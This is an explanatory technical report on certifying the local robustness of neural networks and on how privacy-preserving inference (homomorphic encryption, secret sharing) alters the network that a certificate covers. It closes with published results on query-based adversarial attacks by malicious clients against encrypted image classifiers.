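# Local robustness verification for privacy-preserving neural networks

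## Local robustness, formal verification and private inference

A neural network is locally robust at a particular input if no small change to that input alters its decision. Formal verification means proving mathematically that this holds for all of the infinitely many small changes, whereas testing can only try some of them. Private inference is a family of cryptographic techniques for running a neural network on data that the computer doing the work cannot read. It usually runs a modified version of the trained network, with different arithmetic and often different activation functions, so a proof about the original network does not automatically apply to the modified one.

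Work on robustness is motivated by adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input chosen to make a network err. Zhang, Weng and colleagues note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) that attackers can easily craft images that look the same to people but change a classifier's answer. Some attacks need only the classifier's predictions. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness because a better one may succeed, so researchers seek proofs.

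### Robustness as a positive margin

A feed-forward network computes its answer layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and passes every resulting number through an activation function. The number that enters a neuron's activation function is the neuron's pre-activation. Most work on verification concerns the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With two hidden layers, the network computes

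f(x) = W3 ReLU(W2 ReLU(W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3,

where f(x) holds one score, or logit, for each class. The network decides for the class with the highest logit.

Defining a "small change" requires a distance and a radius, ε. The usual distance is the l-infinity norm, which takes the largest change in any single coordinate. The l-infinity ball of radius ε around an input x0 is therefore a box containing every x whose coordinates each lie within ε of those of x0. For an 8-bit image with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1/255 lets each value move independently by one step up or down.

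The margin is the logit of the correct class y minus that of a rival class j. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, define local robustness as the requirement that the smallest margin in the ball be positive for every rival:

min over ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε of ( f_y(x) − f_j(x) ) > 0, for every j ≠ y.

Verifying a ten-class classifier thus involves nine minimisation problems per input. A certificate is a proof that all nine margins stay positive. It holds for only one input at one radius, so each test image needs its own certificate.

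A network small enough to check by hand makes this concrete. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, and its logits are simply the outputs of the two neurons: ReLU(x1 + x2) for the correct class and ReLU(x1 − x2) for the rival. The margin is

m(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

With x0 = (0.2, 0.4) and ε = 0.2, x1 ranges over [0, 0.4] and x2 over [0.2, 0.6]. At x0, the margin is 0.6. Where x1 ≤ x2, the rival's neuron outputs zero and the margin is x1 + x2, which reaches its minimum of 0.2 at the corner (0, 0.2). Where x1 > x2, the margin is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is at least 0.4. The true minimum over the whole region is therefore 0.2, which is positive, so the network is locally robust at x0.

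### Why verifiers settle for bounds

That argument checked the two cases of a single neuron. With k neurons that may be on or off somewhere in the ball, there can be up to 2^k combinations, and nobody has found a general way to avoid this exponential growth. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early solver for ReLU networks, shows that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. Exact verification is therefore NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle every instance in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network. Zhang and colleagues report that Reluplex could need several hours to find the smallest successful perturbation for one input to a network of 300 neurons.

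So most methods instead compute a provable lower bound on the minimum margin, which is easier. If the bound is positive, the network is robust. If it is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive because either the network is not robust or the bound is too loose.

A verifier's certificates are only reliable if it is sound, meaning that it never certifies a network that is not robust. A complete verifier also settles every case, given enough time. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the developers of PyRAT, a French verification tool, describe it as sound because its output bounds always enclose the true outputs, and as complete for ReLU networks because it always reaches a true-or-false answer if it isn't stopped early.

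### Interval propagation

The simplest sound method passes a range of values through the network. Each input coordinate starts with a lower and an upper limit. For each neuron, the verifier computes the smallest and largest possible pre-activation within those limits, applies the activation function to both ends, and passes the new range to the next layer.

In the example, the pre-activation x1 + x2 lies in [0.2, 1.0], and x1 − x2 lies in [−0.6, 0.2]. After the ReLUs, the ranges are [0.2, 1.0] and [0, 0.2]. The smallest possible difference between a number in the first range and one in the second is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. A certificate requires a positive bound, so interval propagation gives none, although the network is robust.

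The loss occurs because the calculation ignores that both neurons depend on the same input. The sum x1 + x2 equals 0.2 only when x1 is 0, and the difference x1 − x2 equals 0.2 only when x1 is 0.4. No single input satisfies both conditions, but the calculation cannot rule out the combination once each neuron has been reduced to a pair of numbers.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps each neuron's bounds dependent on the input by using two straight lines, one below its activation function and one above it, instead of two numbers. Zhang and colleagues popularized this approach with CROWN, which most of today's strongest verifiers build on.

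Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes z through unchanged. If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, and a straight line describes it exactly. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, calls for an approximation. The tightest straight line above the ReLU on [l, u] is the chord that joins its two end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

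Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues choose α for each neuron based on l and u. Choosing α adaptively, rather than giving the upper and lower lines the same slope, improved their certified bounds by up to 26% over the best comparable method of the time.

The verifier works backwards from the margin. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, then replaces each output with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. Neither replacement can increase the sum, so the result is a lower bound on the margin that is linear in that layer's pre-activations. These are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so the substitution repeats until the bound depends only on the input. The limits l and u for neurons in deeper layers come from the same procedure,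 applied to each neuron instead of the margin.

What remains is a linear function a·x + c that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. Its minimum has a closed form. In the l-infinity ball, each coordinate moves by ε in the unfavourable direction, so

min over the ball of (a·x + c) = a·x0 + c − ε·(|a1| + |a2| + …).

In the running example, the neuron with pre-activation x1 + x2 is stable. The other has l = −0.6 and u = 0.2, so the slope of its chord is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and

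ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 0.25·(x1 − x2 + 0.6).

This neuron enters the margin with a minus sign, which is why the upper line is the one to use. Substituting gives

m(x) ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.25·(x1 − x2 + 0.6) = 0.75·x1 + 1.25·x2 − 0.15.

At x0 the right-hand side is 0.5. Subtracting ε·(0.75 + 1.25) = 0.4 leaves a lower bound of 0.10, which is positive, so the network is certified. The bound is 0.10 below the true minimum of 0.20 because of the chord's error at the worst corner, (0, 0.2). There x1 − x2 = −0.2, and the chord has the value 0.10 while the ReLU outputs zero.

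Zhang and colleagues computed bounds for networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, without a computationally intensive solver. The method works with the ReLU and any other activation function that can be bounded above and below by straight lines. They constructed such lines for the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and the arctangent.

### Branch and bound

If the linear bound is negative, a verifier can still make progress by going back to cases. Branch and bound picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into one part where the neuron's pre-activation is at least zero and one where it is negative. The neuron is exactly linear in each part, so the verifier can drop its chord. The verifier then bounds the margin in both parts, discards any part whose bound is positive, and splits the rest again. Once it has split every unstable neuron, no approximation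 remains, so the method is complete. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how Reluplex fits the same pattern, generating two new problems when it has to split, one for each phase of a ReLU.

Splitting the box on the sign of x1 − x2 completes the example. When x1 − x2 ≥ 0, the margin is 2·x2, which is at least 0.4. When x1 − x2 < 0, the margin is x1 + x2, which is at least 0.2. The exact minimum margin over the box is therefore 0.2.

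In larger networks the condition that defines each part matters too, but plain bound propagation cannot use it. Linear programming solvers can, but they are slow and run poorly on graphics processors. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds the condition into bound propagation. Where z ≥ 0, subtracting β·z from the margin, with β ≥ 0, cannot raise it. The minimum of the altered expression over the whole ball is therefore still a valid lower bound for that part, and the verifier can adjust β by gradient ascent to make the bound as high as possible. The method ran up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programming. If it stops early, the lowest bound among the remaining parts is still sound.

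In the same example, the choice of method limits the radius that a verifier can certify. For any radius ε from 0.1 to 0.3, the same calculations give a lower bound of 0.8 − 4ε with intervals and 0.7 − 3ε with linear bounds, while the true minimum is 0.6 − 2ε.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at ε = 0.2 | Certifies every radius below |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0 | 0.2 |
| Linear bounds | 0.10 | about 0.233 |
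| Branch and bound (exact) | 0.20 | 0.3 |

At radius 0.3 the box reaches the point (−0.1, 0.1), where the two logits tie.

### What verifiers can handle today

Since 2020, tool developers have compared their work at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a genuine counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

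α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds computed on graphics processors with branch and bound, won in 2026, as it had in 2025. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Some of the instances test properties other than robustness, such as whether the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller stays within a set range of a simpler linear model's output, or whether a power-grid model satisfies its physical limits.

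Verification has become much faster on ACAS Xu, a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Networks of this size once took Reluplex hours. The benchmark's 186 instances originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them within a limit of about two minutes per instance, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many.

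A network's size does not reliably indicate how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some of them let only a single pixel vary. Two small vision transformers, with at most 76,000 parameters, were harder. At a radius of 1/255 over the whole image, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 instances within the limit of 100 seconds each.

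Six convolutional image classifiers contributed by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University give a fairer picture of robustness at scale. They were trained to be provably robust. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN attempted 60,000 robustness properties of these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and timed out on 2,994 of them (about 5%). For the worst of the six networks, it timed out on 14%. That network classifies 85% of ordinary test images correctly and is certified robust on 60%, so its actual robustness depends considerably on the undecided cases.

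Kaulen also entered a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds once, without branching. It produced 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN, which does branch, produced 1,982. This gap somewhat overstates the benefit of branching, because the proposers of several benchmarks had removed the instances that plain linear bounds could already prove.

The competition also shows that implementations of sound algorithms can be unsound. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Other errors may have gone unnoticed. ACT, which finished tenth and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, far more than any other tool. Those results may be correct, but the benchmark's proposers had filtered out most instances with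 known counterexamples, and they warn that this version may not expose unsound tools.

Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the decision boundary may count as valid or invalid depending on the software that executes the network. So even in ordinary verification, the proof can be about a slightly idealised version of the function that actually runs. Private inference makes the difference between the two much larger.

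### Private inference

Many companies offer machine learning as a service. A client ordinarily sends an input, such as a medical scan, to a server that runs a trained model on it, and the server's operator can read the input. The operator could instead send the model to the client, but that would give away the operator's intellectual property. Ideally, private inference lets the client get the model's output without revealing the input to the operator or the model to the client.

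One way to do this is homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Manino (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*, gives the core idea as an equation:

enc(x + y) = enc(x) + enc(y).

Adding two ciphertexts produces a ciphertext of the sum. If multiplication works similarly, the server can evaluate any formula made of sums and products. The client encrypts the scan, the server computes only on ciphertexts, and the client decrypts the result with a key that never leaves the client's machine.

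*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino et al., 2026) describes the CKKS encryption scheme (Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song) as the de facto standard for neural networks. CKKS handles approximate real numbers and packs many of them into one ciphertext, so that a single operation acts on all of them. It offers only addition, multiplication and rotation, which shifts the numbers to other positions in the ciphertext. These operations are enough for matrix products but not for a ReLU, because no finite combination of sums and products equals max(0, z). Designers therefore replace the ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it over a limited range. Encryption also leaves a little random noise in the decrypted result. Despite these constraints, the technique has grown fast, and according to Manino the latest schemes can handle language models with 8 billion parameters.

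Another way is secret sharing, the basis of many protocols for secure two-party computation, in which two parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The owner of a number splits it into two random-looking parts that add up to it, and gives one part to the other party. In the running example, the client writes x0 = (0.2, 0.4) in hundredths, as 20 and 40, and works modulo 1,000, so that 1,020 becomes 20. It splits 20 into 713 and 307, and 40 into 158 and 882, then keeps 713 and 158 and sends the other two numbers to the server. Each share alone is uniformly random and carries no information about the input.

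Addition needs no communication. The client adds its shares and gets 871, and the server adds its own and gets 189. These sum to 1,060, which is 60 modulo 1,000. This represents x1 + x2 = 0.60, the pre-activation of the first neuron.

Multiplying two shared numbers x and y takes some help. The standard trick, which Song and colleagues also use, starts from shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product, which the parties receive in advance. They reveal only the differences e = x − a and d = y − b, which look random because a and b are. Since

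x·y = a·b + d·a + e·b + e·d,

each party can then compute a share of the product on its own. If the model's weights are secret as well as the input, even an ordinary matrix product requires this.

The ReLU is difficult here too. For the second neuron, x1 − x2, the client's share is 555 and the server's is 425. They add up to 980, which stands for −20 if the upper half of the range represents negative numbers. The ReLU should turn that into zero, but neither share alone reveals the sign, so the parties need a special protocol for comparisons. Shares are also whole numbers, so every real value has to fit a fixed number of digits, and the computation introduces rounding.

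Polynomials, noise and rounding all change the network's output, so the report's first question is whether the privately computed network is still robust. In the running example, linear bounds guarantee a margin of at least 0.10. If the private version's margin differs from the original's by less than 0.10 everywhere in the box, the decision stays the same. If the difference can be larger, the certificate no longer guarantees the decision, and if it can exceed 0.20, the decision may flip. Answering the question therefore requires either a guaranteed limit on the difference between the two networks or a verifier that works directly on the private version.

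The second question is whether a company and a hospital can establish that the company's model is robust on the hospital's scan without exposing the model's weights or the scan. Every bound in this section was calculated with access to both the weights and the input, and Song and colleagues point out that existing verifiers assume this access. If the hospital is not allowed to share its scans and the company will not share its weights, they cannot carry out even the interval calculation together.

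## How private inference changes the function a network computes

Under CKKS, a trained network changes in two steps, which Kern and colleagues describe. Replacing the activation functions with polynomials turns the trained network f into a polynomial network f_π. A compiler then translates f_π into a sequence of operations on ciphertexts. The client decrypts the final ciphertext and reads f_CKKS(x), which contains an error from each step:

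f_CKKS(x) = f(x) + e_π(x) + e_CKKS(x).

The approximation error, e_π(x) = f_π(x) − f(x), is deterministic once the designer has fixed the polynomials, so a verifier can try to bound it over a whole ball, as it would any other function. The cryptographic error, e_CKKS(x), is random. Encrypting the same scan twice gives slightly different logits, and a guarantee has to allow for that variation.

### A polynomial in place of the ReLU

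In the running example, one quadratic can replace both ReLUs:

p(z) = z²/2 + z/2 + 1/16.

For z ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs z, so the error of p is p(z) − z = (z − 1/2)²/2 − 1/16. For z < 0, the ReLU outputs zero, so the error is p(z) = (z + 1/2)²/2 − 1/16. On [−1, 1] both squares lie between 0 and 1/4, so the error stays between −1/16 and 1/16. It reaches those limits five times with alternating signs, at −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1. By a theorem of Chebyshev, this pattern means that no quadratic has a smaller worst-case error on the interval.

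At x0 = (0.2, 0.4), the pre-activations are 0.6 and −0.2. The ReLUs turn them into the logits 0.6 and 0, while p gives 0.5425 and −0.0175. The margin drops from 0.60 to 0.56.

Outside [−1, 1], the squared term dominates p. At z = −3, for example, the ReLU outputs 0 and p outputs about 3.06. An input that pushes a pre-activation outside the interval where its polynomial approximates the ReLU causes an overflow event, which can ruin the network's whole output.

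Higher-degree polynomials approximate the ReLU more closely but need more successive multiplications, and CKKS allows only a limited number. According to *PAPER* (Chielle, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a polynomial of degree d takes ⌈log2 d⌉ + 1 successive multiplications, the last of them for the coefficients. The degree-119 polynomials that Kern and colleagues use for several image classifiers therefore take eight per layer.

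Some private networks are trained without ReLUs. CryptoNets, an early design from 2016, squares each pre-activation instead. Squaring tends to destabilise training in deeper networks, but Chielle and colleagues trained networks as deep as the 32-layer ResNet-32 with quadratic activations by penalising pre-activations that leave the intended range. The trained function in these designs is already a polynomial, so the only approximation error comes from rounding the coefficients. A certificate for a ReLU network of the same shape does not apply to these networks, because their weights are different.

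### CKKS step by step

CKKS first encodes the input, a vector of up to N/2 numbers, where N is a power of two. It applies an inverse Fourier transform to turn these numbers into the coefficients of a polynomial. Because of this transform, adding or multiplying two such polynomials adds or multiplies the original numbers position by position. CKKS then multiplies the coefficients by a large scaling factor, Δ, and rounds them to integers, which loses any detail smaller than the rounding step.

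In a simplified example that omits the transform, a scaling factor of Δ = 1,000 turns the input (0.2, 0.4) into (200, 400). Real implementations use scaling factors with a dozen or more digits.

Encryption hides the encoded polynomial, m, in a pair of polynomials (c0, c1) whose coefficients are integers modulo a very large number Q. Anyone who holds the secret key s can compute

c0 + c1·s = m + e (modulo Q),

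where e is a small random error. Decryption does not remove this error. Cheon, Kim and colleagues, in *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*, the paper that introduced CKKS, put the noise after the significant figures of the message and treat it like the rounding error of any approximate calculation. In the toy version, errors of +1 and −2 turn 200 and 400 into 201 and 398.

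The noise prevents an eavesdropper from recovering s by solving linear equations. To break the encryption, the eavesdropper would instead have to distinguish pairs of the form (a, a·s + e) from pairs of random polynomials, which is called the Ring Learning With Errors (Ring-LWE) problem. CKKS is secure as long as this problem is infeasible to solve.

In November 2026 Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum algorithm for some versions of this problem. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, does not discuss homomorphic encryption. However, the algorithm applies to the kind of ring that CKKS uses, and its advantage over older attacks grows with the ring's degree. That degree is 256 in the US encryption standards the panel assessed, where the attack is far too slow to be practical, and 32,768 to 131,072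 in Kern and colleagues' experiments. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the quantum computing theorist Aaronson (2026) concludes that Ring-LWE no longer counts as hard for quantum computers, though the attack is impractical for now. A working attack would expose the client's data but would not change the network's output, so robustness certificates would still hold.

To add two encrypted numbers, the server adds their ciphertexts, which also adds their errors. In the toy version, 201 + 398 = 599, which decodes to 0.599 instead of 0.6.

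Multiplying two encoded numbers also multiplies their scales. Squaring 599 gives 358,801 at a scale of Δ² = 1,000,000, because each factor had a scale of Δ = 1,000. The server then divides by Δ and rounds, which is called rescaling, and gets 359, or 0.359 instead of 0.36. Rescaling also reduces the noise. Squaring raised the error from −1 to −1,199, and rescaling brought it back to −1. According to *Low-Latency Bootstrapping for CKKS using Roots of Unity* (2026), rescaling turns a message m into m/Δ and its noise e into roughly e/Δ. A product of two ciphertexts also has three components instead of two, and key switching, the operation that reduces it to two again, adds a little noise.

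Each rescaling also shrinks the modulus. Q is a product of many primes, each about the size of Δ, and each rescaling removes one of these primes. The number of primes, or levels, therefore limits how many multiplications can be done in sequence. Kern and colleagues needed a depth of 21 for a credit-risk network with two hidden layers, 49 for a digit classifier with four hidden layers, and 72 for one with six. Encrypted inference took 1, 39 and 74 seconds respectively on a current laptop processor.

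When the levels run out, a procedure called bootstrapping can raise the ciphertext to a higher level without decrypting it. Bootstrapping is slow, accounting for 72.6% and 82.3% of the running time in two encrypted versions of the 20-layer ResNet20 cited in *Pacifo* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). In CKKS, bootstrapping is itself approximate, so it adds some error, and it does not restore lost digits.

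### How large the cryptographic error is

The scaling factor largely determines the precision. *Private Embedding Lookup with Encrypted Compact Queries under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) gives the number of correct bits per value after an operation as

log2 Δ − ½·log2(h·N) − a small constant,

where h is the number of non-zero coefficients in the secret key. With Δ = 2^45, N = 2^16 and h = 2^8, that is 45 − 12 = 33 bits minus the constant, for an error on the order of 10^−10. Errors from later operations come on top, though they need not grow steadily, because a layer can shrink an error as well as magnify it.

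Kern and colleagues measured the error on samples from each dataset. The largest errors were about 10^−9 for the credit-risk network, 10^−7 for the digit classifiers and 10^−4 for the networks that classify small colour photographs. The largest error was 10^−1 for a network that predicts the remaining life of machine parts, whose outputs range up to about 650. Inputs outside these samples could produce larger errors. CKKS designers can calculate an upper bound in advance from the circuit and the size of the errors that enter it. Kern and colleagues leave a precise probabilistic model of the noise to future work. Manino points out that even small noise might cause an overflow.

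Calling e_CKKS random is a slight simplification, because it includes the error from rounding the input, which is as predictable as in any fixed-point calculation. The term covers every difference between the decrypted output and the polynomial network's exact output. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (2025) lists the sources of error as input rounding, noise in ciphertexts and keys, rescaling, and key switching, and notes that CKKS does not separate them.

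### Extra noise before a result is shared

Decrypted CKKS results can leak the secret key. The raw decrypted polynomial equals c0 + c1·s, so someone who has seen the ciphertext and then receives this polynomial can often solve for s. This risk arises only when the client shares the result, as when a hospital returns decrypted scores to the company running the server.

The remedy is to add more random noise before sharing the result. Li et al., in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (2022), use the mathematics of differential privacy to calculate how much noise is enough. The noise has to be large enough for the worst-case error, even when the actual error in a given ciphertext is far smaller. They show that matching the noise to the actual error is insecure and describe attacks on it.

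A robustness analysis should include the added noise in e_CKKS. The measurements above exclude it, so a shared result can be noticeably less precise than they suggest. If the noise is Gaussian, it is also unbounded.

### Other ways to compute privately

CKKS is one of several techniques, and the choice of technique determines which errors a verifier must handle. BFV and BGV are related homomorphic schemes for exact arithmetic on integers modulo a number t. TFHE is a homomorphic scheme that works on small numbers and can look up a function's value in an encrypted table. In a garbled circuit, one party encrypts the truth tables of a circuit's logic gates, and the other evaluates the circuit without learning the intermediate values. Trusted hardware decrypts the data inside an isolated part of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read.

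| Technique | Activation functions | Precision | Noise in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKKS | Polynomials | Approximate real numbers | Small random error in every result |
| BFV and BGV | Polynomials | Exact integers modulo t | None, until the noise exceeds its budget and the result becomes meaningless |
| TFHE | Any function that fits in a small table, including a low-precision ReLU | Usually a few bits per number | Normally none, with a small chance of a wrong value |
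| Secret sharing | ReLU, through a comparison protocol | Fixed-point numbers | No encryption noise; some protocols round the last digit at random |
| Garbled circuits | ReLU or any other function of bits | Integers or fixed-point numbers of a chosen width | None |
| Trusted hardware | Unchanged | Usually the original floating-point format | None |

In BFV and BGV, unlike in CKKS, decryption rounds away all the noise as long as it stays within a budget set by the encryption parameters. If the noise exceeds that budget, the output is useless. Akram, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Preserving Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, varied these parameters for a network that reads handwritten digits and found settings under which it could not classify correctly. A certificate for a BFV network therefore needs proof that the noise never exceeds the budget, but it needs no allowance for noise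 in the logits.

Secret sharing and garbled circuits can keep the ReLU, which removes the approximation error and leaves mainly rounding error. However, Chielle and colleagues explain that these methods require the client and server to exchange messages throughout the computation, whereas a client using homomorphic encryption sends one ciphertext and waits for the answer.

Many systems combine techniques. Gazelle runs the linear layers under homomorphic encryption and the activations in garbled circuits. Delphi and SAFENet evaluate a few ReLUs in garbled circuits and replace the rest with polynomials, so a verifier for such a network has to handle both kinds of activation. Trusted hardware comes closest to running the original network, so an ordinary robustness certificate applies almost unchanged, but privacy depends on the chip's design rather than on the difficulty of a mathematical problem.

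### When a certificate survives

Suppose a verifier has certified the original network, and the deployed network f̃ differs from it by at most E in every logit, for every input in the ball. In the worst case, the correct class loses E and a rival gains E:

f̃_y(x) − f̃_j(x) ≥ (f_y(x) − E) − (f_j(x) + E) = (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) − 2E.

If the certified lower bound on the margin exceeds 2E, the deployed network's margin is also positive, so the certificate applies to that network too. The bound E has to hold over the whole ball, not just on a set of test inputs.

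In the running example, both pre-activations stay within [−1, 1], so replacing the ReLUs with p changes each logit by at most 1/16 and the margin by at most 0.125. Linear bounds guarantee a margin of 0.10, which is enough to certify the original network but not the private one. Branch and bound finds the exact minimum margin of 0.20, which is enough to certify both, because the private network's margin is then at least 0.075.

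The same condition reduces the radius that each method can certify.

| Method | Original network: every radius below | With p, by transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.2 | below about 0.169 |
| Linear bounds | about 0.233 | below about 0.192 |
| Branch and bound (exact) | 0.3 | up to 0.2 |

The exact method stops at a radius of 0.2 because beyond that the pre-activation x1 + x2 can exceed 1, where the error limit of 1/16 no longer applies. Its margin would be large enough up to a radius of 0.2375. The other two methods stop for a different reason.

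The cryptographic error must fit within the remaining margin. If that margin is 0.075, each logit can be off by just under 0.0375, which is hundreds of times the largest error that Kern and colleagues measured in their classifiers. The approximation error is usually the greater obstacle. For their digit classifier with four hidden layers, the guaranteed limit on this error is 2.93 per logit when the original activation is a ReLU, so a certificate would need a margin above 5.86 to transfer. When the original activation is the GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU that polynomials fit much better, the limit is about 0.0003.

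Because the noise is random, the guarantee may have to be probabilistic. If the chance that the noise in some logit exceeds its allowance is at most δ in any single run, then for each input in the ball, the private network makes the certified decision with probability at least 1 − δ. This is weaker than guaranteeing, with the same probability, that the decision holds for every input in the ball at once. Every query draws fresh noise, so an attacker who sends 1,000 queries has 1,000 chances of causing a failure, and the probability of at least one failure can approach 1,000·δ. Designers can make δ small enough for this not to matter, provided they know how the noise is distributed.

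### Three routes to a guarantee

Transferring a certificate has the advantage that existing verifiers can analyse the original network as usual. Only E needs a separate calculation. If E holds for every possible input, the designer can compute it once and reuse it for each certificate.

This approach can give an overly pessimistic guarantee because it subtracts the largest error from the smallest margin, even if they occur at different inputs. In the example, the margin falls by the full 0.125 at (0.25, 0.25), where the correct logit falls by 1/16 and the rival's rises by 1/16. The original margin there is 0.5, so the polynomial network still has a margin of 0.375. The original margin is smallest at the corner (0, 0.2), where both logits fall by 0.0175 and the margin stays at 0.20. The transferred guarantee of 0.075 is therefore lower than the polynomial network's actual margin at both points.

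A verifier that analyses the polynomial network itself can avoid this loss. It must allow only for the cryptographic error, and it is the natural choice for networks trained with polynomials from the start. However, the leading tools were developed around the ReLU. Branch and bound can remove every approximation from a ReLU network, but a polynomial stays curved however often the verifier splits. Kern and colleagues note that many of the best techniques do not readily apply to polynomials of high degree.

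The remaining option is to build the guarantee into the design or the inference procedure. A designer can compute guaranteed ranges for all pre-activations and then fit the polynomials to those ranges, which rules out overflow events before any input is encrypted. Alternatively, the server can classify many randomly perturbed copies of the encrypted input and take a vote. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, a statistical bound gives a radius within which the winning class cannot change, except with a small chance of error. This certificate covers the private classifier as it runs, including its polynomials, and requires no analysis of its weights, but it multiplies the computation needed for inference. At 39 seconds per image, a thousand copies run one after another would take almost 11 hours.

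## Attacks on encrypted models by the clients who query them

Encryption does not stop adversarial inputs. In private inference the client chooses the input, encrypts it and decrypts the scores, so a client who wants to fool the model can do everything that an attacker on an ordinary prediction service can. The server cannot see the images, so it loses some of its usual defences, such as rejecting suspicious images or noticing that a client has sent many near-copies of the same one. Experiments have only partly settled whether the encrypted model is also easier to fool than an ordinary one.

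### The malicious client

Most private inference protocols assume a semi-honest client, who follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the messages. In *Muse*, Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues dropped this assumption for the client but kept it for the server, because a service has one operator with a reputation to lose and many clients, any one of whom could attack the model. They showed that in many leading protocols, a client who breaks the rules can learn the model's weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only the model's answers. Their protocol prevents this, but its online phase takes about twice as long as that of a comparable semi-honest protocol.

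Such a protocol does not help against adversarial inputs, because a client can follow every rule while sending a misleading image, encrypting it correctly and receiving the model's exact output. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) extends the malicious-client model to this case. Its example is a face-recognition login, where an ordinary user looks for an image that the model misidentifies as an administrator.

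The example needs a further assumption, because if only the client can decrypt the result, a dishonest client could lie about it without attacking the model. Fooling the model helps the client when the result reaches someone else in a form the client cannot alter, or when the client uses the private service to practise an attack on another system that runs the same model.

### Does private inference make a model easier to fool?

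These attacks need only the scores. The client changes the image slightly, sends it, and keeps the change if the score of the correct class falls. Repeating this gradually lowers the margin. An untargeted attack succeeds when any wrong class scores highest, and a targeted attack succeeds only when a class the attacker chose does. Each step takes at least one query, and queries on encrypted data are slow, so an attacker wants to use as few as possible.

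Xue, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Audit and Improve Robustness of Private Neural Networks on Encrypted Data*, were the first to ask how robust private networks are. They tested small convolutional networks that used squaring as the activation function on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and retinal photographs from a diabetes screening dataset. The networks for the two photographic datasets had three convolution blocks and two further layers, and computed with 10-bit and 16-bit numbers. They specify the BFV encryption scheme, which is exact, so encryption itself doesn't change the networks' decisions. Any difference in robustness from an ordinary network must come from the squaring, the low precision or the training.

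In the one direct comparison, SimBA-DCT, an existing attack, had a targeted success rate about 80% lower on a private network than on an ordinary one. In the main results, however, the same attack succeeded 74% of the time on the private CIFAR-10 network, so the comparison must come from a different setting. The size of the difference is therefore weak evidence of how much harder private networks are to fool in general.

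An attack may also do badly on an unfamiliar kind of network because it is poorly suited to that network. Xue and colleagues then designed an attack for private networks, PNet-Attack, which makes broad, smooth changes to the image first and fine-grained ones later, in smaller steps. With up to 100 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, it succeeded more often than two established attacks.

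| Attack on the private network | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | Retinas, untargeted | Retinas, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 85.6% | 71.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| SimBA-DCT | 78.3% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 51.5% |
| PNet-Attack | 94.4% | 94.2% | 89.9% | 76.5% |

In 2026 Xue and colleagues presented the attack again under the name PI-Attack, with identical figures, so the later paper adds no independent confirmation. They report that the attack needs 3 to 8 times fewer queries than the best attacks designed for ordinary inference, and conclude that private inference makes a malicious client considerably more powerful.

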